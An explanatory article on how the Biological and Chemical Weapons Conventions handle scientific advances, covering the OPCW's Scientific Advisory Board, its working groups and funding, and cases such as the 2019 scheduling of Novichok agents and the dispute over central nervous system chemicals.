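# Science and technology review in the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions

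## The two treaties and how science can overtake their wording

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), most of the world's states have given up weapons that act through disease or poison. Chemists and biologists keep discovering agents, and ways of making them, that the treaties' drafters could not have known about. The members of each treaty therefore need a way to notice relevant advances and decide whether the rules still cover them. Diplomats call this work science and technology review.

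The BWC, the older treaty, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It has 189 members, called States Parties, and four more states have signed but not ratified it. Kiribati became the 189th member in May 2025 (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025).

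Members of the BWC promise never to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful purposes, and not to help anyone else obtain them. The promise does not mention use. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains that the ban on use comes from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the BWC reaffirms, and that defensive research remains legal. UNODA still describes use as "effectively" prohibited under the BWC. That seems a fair reading, since a state that may not make or hold a weapon has no lawful way to use one. The members have also endorsed this reading in an additional understanding, which is a statement agreed at a review conference about what the treaty's words cover.

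The CWC bans the use of chemical weapons outright, along with their development, production, stockpiling and transfer, and obliges members to destroy the stocks they hold. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN member states outside it, according to the encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

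### A ban defined by purpose

Both treaties ban every agent or toxic chemical unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, is used instead of a list of banned weapons. It appears in Article I of the BWC and in the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon in Article II.

| | BWC, Article I | CWC, Article II |
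|---|---|---|
| Substances | Microbes, other biological agents and toxins | Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to form them) |
| Origin and method of production | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Victims | None specified | Humans or animals |
| Permitted purposes | Preventing disease, protection, and other peaceful purposes | Peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare; law enforcement, including domestic riot control |
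| Limit on amounts | Types and quantities need a peaceful justification | Types and quantities must be consistent with the permitted purpose |
| Hardware | Weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use | Munitions and devices designed to cause harm through toxic chemicals, and equipment designed for use directly with them |

The criterion has two conditions, and a holder must meet both. The purpose must be permitted, and the quantity must be in proportion to it. The OPCW calls the second condition the "principle of consistency" in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. According to the same page, the CWC defines permitted purposes but not weapons purposes, so any purpose that isn't permitted is banned. A choking gas that a waterworks buys to disinfect drinking water is an ordinary industrial product, but it becomes a chemical weapon if an army buys it to fill shells.

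This wording meant that the negotiators did not have to predict future developments. The CWC already covers chemicals that nobody has yet made, and the BWC likewise covers engineered microbes. It also means that governments have a great deal to monitor. Each CWC member must ensure that all toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes, which the OPCW, in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, calls "a very broad obligation".

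The two articles also differ in ways that matter for new science. The CWC defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes. The BWC defines neither "biological agent" nor "toxin", and it does not say who or what the victim must be, so it can be read to cover attacks on crops and even equipment. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen the treaty should cover the whole range of threats, from those against agriculture and materiel to those that artificial intelligence (AI) makes possible.

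The missing definitions also leave room for legal disputes over borderline cases. Commercial suppliers now make DNA and RNA to order, and a customer with the right skills could build an agent from the pieces. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) applies the rules of treaty interpretation and concludes that the ban covers such synthetic nucleic acids. It argues that member states therefore have a duty to control them, in particular by having suppliers screen customers and the sequences they order. The position is reasoned, but Article I does not mention nucleic acids, so its wording alone would not settle the matter if a government disagreed.

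Both treaties cover toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Toxins are biological in origin and chemical in their action, so a state that stockpiled one for war would breach both the BWC and the CWC.

### What the schedules do

An inspector can measure what is in a tank but has to infer its purpose from the amount, the equipment nearby and the paperwork. The CWC therefore supplements its general ban with three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors may check.

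The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria for each schedule. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a similarly high risk, such as those whose structure closely resembles that of a chemical already in Schedule 1. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in large quantities but that have been used as weapons, could be, or are important for making them.

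The duties grow lighter from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. A member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. For Schedule 3, a site must make an advance declaration if it expects to produce more than 30 tonnes of a chemical in the coming year, according to the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Some entries cover whole families of related compounds, so the schedules include more chemicals than they have entries. *Handbook on Chemicals*, from India's National Authority for the CWC, lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members declared between 1997 and the end of 2023.

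The schedules determine where inspectors routinely look, but according to the annex they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". That definition is in Article II, which determines what is illegal.

To see how the two work together, suppose a drug company looking for a new anaesthetic makes a compound, Q, that no chemist has described before. In animal tests, a tiny dose is lethal.

Although Compound Q is new, it is a toxic chemical under Article II because it can kill through its action on life processes. It is not a chemical weapon in the company's hands, because the company keeps it for research, which is a permitted purpose, and holds only a few grams, a sensible amount for that purpose.

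Now suppose that a defence ministry orders 500 kilograms of the compound and has a contractor build devices to spray it over troops. This is not a permitted purpose, so the whole stock is a chemical weapon. The CWC treats each component as a weapon in its own right, even if the compound is stored in plain drums in one town and the sprayers in another. Claiming that the stock is for testing gas masks would not change its status. Protection is a permitted purpose, but testing masks takes very little of a chemical this toxic, so 500 kilograms fails the condition on quantity.

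The schedules, by contrast, do not cover Compound Q, which is neither listed itself nor part of a listed family. Members must declare plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but only above thresholds of 30 or 200 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical. So unless the ministry admits to having a weapon, it has nothing to declare, and inspectors have no routine reason to visit. Another member that became suspicious could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site of its choosing. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes that the organisation's Executive Council can stop such a visit only by a three-quarters majority.

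If the members later added compound Q to Schedule 1, any plant making it would have to report it and accept inspections, but the ministry's stock would be as illegal as before. Conversely, a defence laboratory may lawfully keep a small, declared amount of a Schedule 1 nerve agent to test gas masks. Whether a chemical is on a schedule does not by itself determine whether it is a weapon or whether it is legal to own.

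The definitions used for industrial declarations can also become outdated. Article VI of the CWC relies on a definition of "production" as the formation of a chemical through chemical reaction, and the rules on unlisted organic chemicals refer to production "by synthesis". These words suit a conventional chemical plant, but it is less obvious how they apply to a tank of engineered cells that make the same product. According to OPCW reports, the Director-General drew attention to the scope of "production by synthesis" at the seventeenth session of the Scientific Advisory Board, the independent experts who advise on science, and the topic was still on the agenda two sessions later. A small expert group also examined biological production of chemicals in the OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014).

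### Who runs each treaty

Article VIII of the CWC establishes an international organisation to implement the treaty, the OPCW, which is based in The Hague and has three organs.

The Conference of the States Parties is the highest of them. It meets once a year, and each member has one vote. It tries to decide matters of substance by consensus, meaning that no member objects. If that fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to look for a compromise. If there is still no consensus, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough.

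The Executive Council handles business between those meetings. It has 41 members, whom the Conference elects for two years from regional groups. Most groups reserve some of their seats for the countries with the largest chemical industries. The Council also considers doubts about whether a member country is complying, and in grave and urgent cases it takes the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

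The Technical Secretariat, under the Director-General, employs the inspectors. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. They check declarations, inspect sites, oversee the destruction of weapons, investigate alleged attacks, and send samples to independent laboratories whose competence the OPCW tests (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025). In November 2026 the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria that August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). The bombs came from stocks that the Assad government had never declared, which shows that even the stronger of the two systems can miss what a determined state hides, at least for a time.

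The BWC has no equivalent. Its members hold a review conference about every five years, most recently in 2022, with the next due in 2027. Between conferences they hold a yearly Meeting of States Parties, set at three days for each year from 2023 to 2026. A separate Working Group has 15 days a year over the same period to negotiate ways of strengthening the treaty. The Implementation Support Unit, which organises these meetings and helps members with their obligations, has existed since 2006. The 2022 conference enlarged it from three staff to four.

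The BWC also has no inspectors or any other system of verification. Members exchange yearly reports on subjects such as their high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, but nobody has the authority to check these reports on site. The record for one year was 113 reports, from about 60 per cent of members, according to the Implementation Support Unit as of September 2025. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but the Arms Control Association points out that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Council has never carried one out. Russia asked for one in 2022 but did not win enough votes.

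Governments tried to negotiate a binding protocol with verification measures in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. People often call the BWC weak because it has no such protocol. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on its meetings since 2006, accepts that description only in part in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared over the past half-century, and Guthrie gives the treaty a large share of the credit. That claim is hard to test, since few states would advertise a programme. Still, because the BWC has no organisation, it has no Director-General to request scientific advice when a new technique appears and no standing staff of scientists to give it.

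### The clauses that require science review

Both treaties require their members to keep up with science. Article XII of the BWC provides for a conference to review how the treaty is working, and requires the conference to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". The article scheduled only one such conference, five years after entry into force, but members have since agreed to keep holding them.

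Article VIII, paragraph 22, of the CWC similarly requires the Conference to hold special review sessions after the treaty's fifth and tenth years, and every five years after that unless the members decide otherwise. These reviews must also consider relevant scientific and technological developments.

The important difference is that paragraph 21(h) of the CWC makes the review of science a general task of the Conference, with no five-year interval, and instructs the Conference to have the Director-General set up the Scientific Advisory Board. Article XII of the BWC also requires a review of science but assigns no one to prepare it. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* connects the Board to verification. Once the negotiators had agreed that an organisation would inspect chemical industry as well as old stockpiles, they realised that it would have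 to keep up with chemistry. In its report to the 2018 review conference, which the OPCW published, the Board similarly noted that science bears directly on the central articles of the treaty, from the definition of a chemical weapon to declarations and the analysis of samples.

Many BWC members have come to think that a brief look at science every five years is too little. CBW Events' *Opening of WG6 and setting the scene for discussion of S&T developments* (2025) reports this view and adds a second difficulty, which more frequent meetings alone would not solve. Identifying an advance is easier than working out what it implies for the treaty, and opinions about the implications of gene editing and AI, the paper's two examples, have shifted or are still forming.

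### Four ways for science to overtake a text

Science can leave the wording of a treaty behind in at least four ways:

- A new agent can be missing from a list. Compound Q is an example: the ban applies to it at once, but the duty to declare it does not apply until the members change the schedules.
- A new production route can fall outside a definition. If a government decides that engineered cells do not produce a chemical "by synthesis", a plant that uses them may go undeclared even though its product is the same.
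- Someone can find a new use for a permitted purpose. The CWC allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, which suggests tear gas, but some governments feared that the same words might shelter aerosols of much stronger chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and the Conference voted on the matter in 2021 at the session that Quinn, in *OPCW: 26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, summarised.
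- A capability can exist as information and not as material. Both treaties forbid helping others to acquire weapons, which can cover the passing on of know-how, but their core definitions concern substances and hardware, and a computer file with the design of a virus is neither; in August 2026 the Chair of the BWC Working Group cited reports of AI-designed viruses unknown in nature, according to CBW Events, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse.

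## How the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board works

The Scientific Advisory Board is supposed to identify advances in chemistry that the CWC's wording does not cover. It has 25 seats for scientists from member states, and since 2023 it has met once a year in The Hague. It writes reports for the OPCW's Director-General, and the Director-General and member states decide what to do next. The Board cannot change the CWC's chemical schedules, order an inspection or spend money.

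### Legal basis

Two paragraphs of Article VIII provide the Board's legal basis. Under paragraph 21(h), the Board advises the Director-General so that he or she can give specialised advice on science and technology to the Conference, the Executive Council or individual members. Paragraph 45 makes the Director-General responsible for organising the Board.

Governments took about ten years to settle this arrangement. According to The Trench, France first proposed a scientific council in 1987, and argued two years later that science is universal and could therefore give an objective view of developments that affect the treaty. The other delegations came to accept the idea, partly because the drafts were deliberately vague about how the Director-General and the member states would share control. This left the question of control unresolved, and the commission that prepared the OPCW's launch worked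 from 1993 to 1997 without agreeing on terms of reference for the Board. The member states adopted terms in December 1997, seven months after the treaty took effect, and the Board first met in September 1998.

### Who sits on the Board

The Conference's decision *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004) contains the board's current terms of reference, as amended that year. Each member state may nominate one or more experts. The Director-General consults the member states and then appoints 25 of the nominees, aiming for a wide range of scientific fields and a fair distribution among regions. Only citizens of member states are eligible. Terms last three years, and nobody may serve more than two in a row. An OPCW factsheet, *The Scientific Advisory Board*, gives the same figures and adds that the 25 experts come from 25 countries.

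Terms end at different times, so the membership changes gradually. Five new members joined in January 2024 and four in January 2025, and seven were due to leave at the end of 2025.

Members serve "in their individual capacity", so they speak as scientists and not for their governments. They must tell the Director-General about any activity that could affect their impartiality, or appear to. They follow a code of conduct and elect their own Chair every year. Günter Povoden, who chaired the May 2024 session, described the Board's advice as objective, impartial and free from political influence, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024).

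That description looks a little generous given the following year's list of participants. Of the 23 members who took part in April 2025, at least nine worked for military or defence institutions or had retired from one. They included employees of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and of the British government's defence laboratory. Another member came from the Malaysian government office that carries out the CWC. A practical reason for this is that much of the world's expertise in detecting chemical weapons is in defence laboratories. Still, a scientist who works for a defence ministry may find it awkward to contradict that ministry, whatever the terms of reference require.

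The Board's terms of reference leave the voting rule for its advice to rules of procedure, which the Director-General issues after notifying the Executive Council. The Board adopted its April 2025 report by consensus and chose its Chair and Vice-Chair for 2026 the same way.

### How a question reaches the Board

The Director-General sends the Board some of its questions. *Scientific Advisory Board*, the OPCW's list of the Board's documents, includes advice from 2014 and 2017 on which riot control agents (the irritants that police use) members have to declare. It also includes a 2016 reply on how well samples of chemical weapons keep in storage. The Director-General can ask the Board to judge whether a verification method is scientifically sound, and the Technical Secretariat can also ask for technical advice. The Board may also advise on changes to the schedules that member states propose.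 The Conference and the Executive Council can each request an extra meeting of the Board.

The Board also looks for new subjects itself. It invites researchers to describe their work and then considers whether the treaty's members need to know about it. In May 2024 it heard seven outside briefings on subjects including machine learning, drones and laboratory automation. At the end of that session it recommended a working group on AI, which started on 1 January 2025.

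The Board's largest task is writing a report for each review conference. It met three times a year in 2021 and 2022 and produced its report for the fifth conference in February 2023. Preparations for the sixth were under way by May 2024. The Board's secretary, the OPCW official Peter Hotchkiss, worked backwards from an assumed conference date and recommended finishing the report by early autumn 2027. Members have drawn a large diagram of possible topics and argue over each one's place in it. In April 2025, they debated whether enough had happened in several topics since the last report to justify including them.

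### Temporary working groups

A session of four or five days is too short for a hard technical question, so the Director-General can set up a temporary working group after consulting the Board. The Board's Chair picks a Board member to lead the group, subject to the Director-General's approval. The Director-General appoints the other experts, either from lists that member states provide or on the Board's suggestion. They can include people from industry and universities who do not sit on the Board. The group gets written questions and a deadline.

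The group on chemical forensics is typical. Chemical forensics is the study of what a sample can reveal beyond the chemical's identity, such as where or how it was made and how it was stored. The group had a two-year mandate and planned six meetings. Its four subgroups covered the state of the field, future capabilities, methods, and ways to improve what the OPCW can do. The group first met online in March 2024. By its fifth meeting, in Helsinki in June 2025, members were revising a draft of the final report, and the subgroups had met online between meetings, according to an OPCW summary (2025).

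The group identified fairly mundane problems. Laboratories have little reference data to compare samples with. Security rules prevent some of them from using online AI tools, and many analysts have no experience with such tools.

These are the groups in the OPCW's document list since 2013:

| Group | Subject | First meeting report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence of chemistry and biology | Overlap between the two sciences, including biological production of chemicals | Before April 2013 | June 2014 |
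| Education and outreach | Teaching chemists about the treaty and responsible practice | Before February 2013 | November 2014 |
| Verification | New approaches to checking compliance | March 2013 | June 2015 |
| Investigative science and technology | Methods for investigating suspected attacks | February 2018 | December 2019 |
| Analysis of biotoxins | Identifying toxins from living organisms | May 2021 | April 2023 |
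| Chemical forensics | Tracing the origin of a chemical | May 2024 | Expected in early 2026 |
| Artificial intelligence | Risks and uses of AI under the treaty | April 2025 | March 2026 |

Most of the groups took around two years. The Director-General gave the AI group only one, because the field was changing quickly. A finished report goes first to the Board and then to the Director-General. The groups also build on each other's work. The forensics group, for example, started from the findings of the group on investigative science.

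### Who pays

The OPCW's regular budget pays for very little of the Board's work. Under the 2004 decision, it covers travel and daily expenses for the Board's annual meeting, and any other meeting must be "at no cost to the OPCW". *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024), an unsigned blog essay, points out that members contribute their time on top of their regular jobs.

Donors pay for most of the rest. The OPCW keeps a trust fund for the Board and appealed for contributions to it at least five times between 2015 and 2022. In April 2025 the Board thanked Mexico and the Philippines for recent contributions. It also thanked the European Union and the United States, whose money had made the two current working groups possible.

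Donor funding is an unreliable way to support a permanent function of the treaty, because a group whose work takes two years needs donors whose priorities stay the same for two years. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. That money was for field work, not the Board, but the halt shows that a major supporter of the OPCW can withdraw.

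Voluntary funding could also affect the choice of subjects. A donor that pays for one working group and not another influences which questions get a thorough answer, even if it never comments on the science. This does not seem to have happened with the AI group, since the Board itself had asked for it. The risk would be greater for a subject that the Board considered urgent but no rich member state wanted to examine.

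### The April 2025 session

The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) describes the Board's meeting of 1 to 4 April 2025. Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, opened the session by telling members that AI was a priority, but he asked them to keep watching synthetic biology, industrial biotechnology, 3D printing, laboratory automation and drones. He also asked them to be ready to help in Syria, where inspectors expected to visit more than 100 sites.

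Volunteers formed a committee to draft the report during the session. The chairs of the two working groups described their progress, and OPCW staff gave updates on the organisation's laboratory and on Syria and Ukraine. Ten outside speakers then presented research, most of it on detection. Michael Weller, from a German materials institute, described scattering confetti-like paper sensors that change colour when they touch a hazardous chemical. A drone photographs them, and software uses the pictures to map the contamination. In an outdoor test the system located acid spills.

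The Board's experience is most useful in the discussions after such talks. Members asked Weller how anyone would spread the confetti evenly or see it on contaminated soil. After a talk on printed biosensors, they asked why so few portable devices had reached the field when laboratories had produced so many prototypes.

On the last day, the Board adopted its report and recommendations. It proposed workshops on seven subjects before the next review conference, and a second workshop on equipment that inspectors can carry into the field. It also asked the Secretariat to recruit more staff with expertise in emerging technologies.

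### The Director-General's reply

Arias sent his written reply to the Executive Council on 10 June 2025. The terms of reference do not require the Director-General to answer the Board, but Directors-General have regularly done so since at least 2012. The OPCW (2023) issued the reply to the 2023 session within a month of its close, and the *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2024) took about five weeks. The 2025 reply took a little over two months.

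In that reply, the *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2025), Arias agreed with nearly everything but committed to little, as three of the recommendations show.

The first concerned chemicals that act on the central nervous system, which are at issue in the dispute over law enforcement. The Board suggested a full working group on the science of these chemicals in its 2023 report to the review conference and raised the idea again in May 2024. By April 2025 it was asking only for a workshop. Arias named these chemicals as one of the three most useful subjects on the list, along with cheap sensors and medical preparedness.

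A second workshop was to cover the chemicals that members added to the schedules in 2019. The Board wanted to compile the scientific literature on them and find gaps in it. It had already made this request in 2023 and 2024, and repeated it in its 2025 report. Arias supported the Board's list of topics as a whole, but said the workshops should take place "where possible" and did not single this one out.

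In 2024 the Board suggested that the Secretariat hire or borrow experts in fields such as AI and synthetic biology, and it raised the point again in 2025. Arias replied that the recommendation fitted well with the organisation's focus on science, but he did not mention any new posts, money or dates.

In a talk that the Board arranged in April, one speaker discussed pesticides, many of which are toxic enough to worry the OPCW even though farmers depend on them. In his June reply, Arias also formally asked the Board to study pesticides for its report to the next review conference, with particular attention to the agricultural drones and sprayers that disperse them.

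The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025), which covers the Council's meeting of 8 to 11 July, has two sentences on the Board. They record that the Secretariat had circulated the Board's report and that the Council "noted" the Director-General's response. In diplomatic usage, noting a document means acknowledging it without approving or rejecting its contents.

The Council can decide technical matters, and at the same session it adopted three decisions on which reference data to add to, or remove from, the database that the OPCW uses to identify chemicals. The Director-General had submitted specific lists for its approval. The Board's report came with no such request, so the Council had nothing to decide. Before a recommendation can become a rule, the Director-General or a member state must draft a proposal and ask for a decision.

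The Board's Chair also addresses the yearly Conference, and the Board has briefed member states after many of its sessions. A sympathetic government can use these occasions to take up a recommendation, but no government is obliged to do so.

### Into 2026

The fortieth session was scheduled for 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's summary of the AI group's third meeting (2025). Matteo Guidotti, an Italian chemist, had been elected to chair the Board for the year. The AI group's report came out on 3 March, and the forensics group had also planned to finish its report in time for the Board to consider it at the session.

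At least one government, the UK, responded before the Board met. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* in March 2026, it welcomed the Board's recommendations on emerging technologies and said that the OPCW's long-term viability depended on its ability to adapt. Arias has since left office, so his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, now has to decide which recommendations to pursue.

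### Is it a weakness that nobody has to act?

The Board's repeated requests suggest that a recommendation can win general approval every year without being acted on, because no rule requires the Director-General to accept or refuse it by a certain date. The Council can note the Director-General's reply and take no further action. Over time this may also discourage the Board from asking for much, though the move from a working group to a workshop on central nervous system chemicals is too little evidence to show that it has.

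There is a serious argument for keeping the Board's findings advisory. If a finding automatically added a chemical to the schedules, companies that make the chemical would face declarations and inspections, and some armed forces might have to explain their research. Their governments would then have a strong reason to nominate loyal people and tell them how to vote. At present, a scientist can agree with a colleague from a rival country about what a chemical does without committing either government to anything.

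The April 2025 session gives this argument some support. Members from China, India, Pakistan and the United States took part, and the Board adopted its report by consensus. The report recommended a workshop on central nervous system chemicals, a subject on which governments had to vote in 2021 because they could not reach consensus. But a workshop is easy to agree on, and a consensus rule can lead members to leave out whatever they disagree about. Only a finding that clearly hurt a powerful member state would properly test the Board's independence.

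The Board's distance from decisions also protects it from only some kinds of pressure. Governments still nominate the members and employ many of them, and a working group can meet only if donors fund it. Paying for the groups from the regular budget would make the Board more independent, but every member state would have to pay more.

The Director-General could reply to each recommendation with a yes or a no, a reason and a date without limiting what the Board can say, so the argument for independence does not justify leaving recommendations unanswered. The OPCW has done something similar at least once, in September 2014, when the Director-General issued a report on the follow-up to the scientific recommendations made to the 2013 review conference.

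## From scientific advice to a changed rule: three chemical weapons cases

Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board becomes a rule only if a government takes it up and enough other members of the CWC agree. In three disputes over the treaty's wording, this process has lasted decades. Members added the nerve agents known as Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, 27 years after the first public reports about them. In 2021 they decided that police may not use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, 19 years after Russian forces used such an aerosol in a Moscow theatre. Since 1998 they have also been discussing whether a chemical made by living cells is "produced by synthesis", and they appear never to have agreed.

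### How members can change the rules

Any member may propose a change to the Chemical Weapons Convention under Article XV. The procedure depends on which part of the treaty the member wants to change.

| | Full amendment | Simplified procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | The articles, and a few protected parts of the annexes | Administrative or technical changes to the annexes, and every change to the schedules |
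| First step | At least a third of the members must support further discussion within 30 days of the proposal's circulation | The Director-General evaluates the proposal within 60 days of receiving it |
| Second step | A special conference meets, at least 60 days after circulation | The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of the Director-General's receipt of the proposal |
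| Approval | A majority of all members vote in favour and none votes against | Automatic, if no member objects within 90 days of receiving a recommendation to adopt |
| Effect of one objection | A single vote against defeats the amendment | The Conference decides at its next session |
| Entry into force | 30 days after every member that voted in favour has ratified | 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or Conference sets another period |

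The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, so at least 65 would have to support holding an amendment conference and at least 97 would have to vote for the amendment. A single vote against would defeat it, though countries can abstain without blocking it. Each country that voted in favour would then have to ratify the text, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament.

Under the simplified procedure, members have 10 days to acknowledge the Council's recommendation and 90 days to object to it. If no member objects, the change is approved without a vote. An objection delays the change but cannot block it by itself, because the Conference then treats the proposal as a matter of substance and can pass it by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An unopposed change that used the full time at every stage would take about 360 days from proposal to entry into force.

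Only a member state can start either procedure. The Director-General can evaluate a proposal but not submit one, and Article XV does not mention the Board.

Members can also agree on how to interpret the treaty without changing its text. Article VIII lets the Conference decide any question related to the treaty, again by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. These decisions need no ratification, so they appeal to governments that could never get an amendment past their opponents.

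### The Novichok nerve agents

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichoks in secret in the 1970s. Two Russian chemists, Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fedorov, revealed the programme in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, the same month that negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the CWC. The CWC's schedules did not include the new agents. Mirzayanov later moved to the United States and in 2008 published a memoir, *State Secrets*, with much more information about the agents.

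In its October 2012 report to the third review conference, the Board mentioned that a former Soviet scientist had written about Novichoks. The Board said it had too little information to comment on their existence or properties.

That answer was defensible, since the scientists depend on published research and on what governments choose to tell them. Some governments probably knew more but had a reason to keep quiet, because an entry in the schedules describes a chemical family to everyone, including people who might want to make it. As a result of this caution, the Novichoks, like the imaginary Compound Q, remained illegal as weapons, but no one had to declare them.

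On 4 March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. At Britain's request, the OPCW sent a team to collect samples, and its findings led Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü to ask the Board for advice on new types of nerve agents. On 2 May he also asked member states for information in the OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018).

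The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board 2018* (2019) dates the Board's reply to 3 July 2018. Three days earlier, two more people had fallen ill from the same agent in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died on 8 July.

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | Two Russian chemists reveal the programme | |
| 29 October 2012 | The Board reports that it has too little information to comment | 241 |
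| 4 March 2018 | Salisbury poisoning | 64 |
| 2 May 2018 | The Director-General, who has asked the Board for advice, asks members for information | 1.9 |
| 3 July 2018 | The Board replies | 2.0 |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose a change to Schedule 1 | 3.4 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends it | 3.0 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts it, along with a Russian proposal | 10.4 |
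| 7 June 2020 | The changes enter into force | 6.3 |

Van den IJssel (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Paul van den IJssel*, told the Council on behalf of the Netherlands that members had never before had to consider a technical change to Schedule 1. The joint proposal covered two families of chemicals, and Russia's own proposal, submitted at the end of November 2018, covered five. Both proposals included the Salisbury agent, as CBW Events reported, although the two sides disagreed about who had used it.

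The Article XV deadlines kept the joint proposal moving. Üzümcü's successor, Fernando Arias, issued his evaluation on 14 December, the 59th of the 60 days allowed. In a statement published by the OPCW (2019), the European Union noted the Secretariat's conclusion that both families met the criteria for Schedule 1. According to the OPCW (2019) report of the Council's meeting, the sponsors had a draft decision ready on 9 January. The Council approved it on 14 January, 90 days after the proposal.

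The Council acted by consensus, with Russia recording its disagreement but not blocking the text. Russia's mission in The Hague called the proposal politically motivated, according to the Arms Control Association. Canada's ambassador, Sabine Nolke, wrote that Russia "dissociated itself from consensus but did not break", The Defense Post reported.

According to the text of the November decision published by the Government of Canada, one member then objected within the 90 days allowed, and the proposal went to the Conference. The Associated Press reported that Russia at first objected to the changes but relented after proposing its own additions. The Conference considered the two proposals together and adopted both by consensus. They added four entries to Schedule 1, fewer than the five families Russia had originally wanted.

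The joint proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force. Without the objection it could have taken about 360, roughly eight months less. But the delay may have helped bring Russia on board. Russia ended up supporting the change, which it had called political, and it probably would not have done so in a vote in April or May.

The ban already covered Novichoks, but news reports described the result as adding them to a list of banned substances. Nolke more accurately said that the chemicals would now be subject to declaration and verification.

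#### What scheduling did not supply

The change created duties to declare the new chemicals, but inspectors still lacked the knowledge they needed to find and handle them. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) described a "paucity of information" about all four entries. Laboratories lacked reference data for identifying the chemicals and their breakdown products. The Board also asked for data on their toxicity, on signs of exposure in people and plants, on whether protective suits and decontamination methods work against them, and on medical treatment. Some of these data concerned the safety of OPCW inspectors.

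Arias agreed, and in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023) he urged members to share the information they had. CBW Events' *The closing of the Fifth Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) reports that the review conference that received both documents in May 2023 ended without agreement on a substantive outcome. Governments had agreed within 21 months of the Salisbury attack to list the agents, but five years after the attack they had shared so little about them that the gaps still hampered inspections.

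### Chemicals that act on the central nervous system

On 23 October 2002, Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Three days later, Russian special forces released an aerosol into the building to knock out everyone inside, then stormed it. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the chemical. Russia's health minister said it was based on a derivative of an opioid, a type of drug that anaesthetists use to relieve pain.

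The CWC permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as unscheduled chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. An opioid that stops people breathing does not fit that definition. But the word "including" suggests that law enforcement is wider than riot control, and a government could argue that police may use other toxic chemicals as well. On that reading, it could also develop, stockpile and practise spraying them, and justify this as law enforcement.

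Switzerland raised the issue of incapacitating chemicals at the 2008 review conference. According to Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, Australia and later the United States joined Switzerland, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had been working on the issue even earlier. The Board took it up at its September 2012 session, and its fullest advice appears in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, issued in April 2018.

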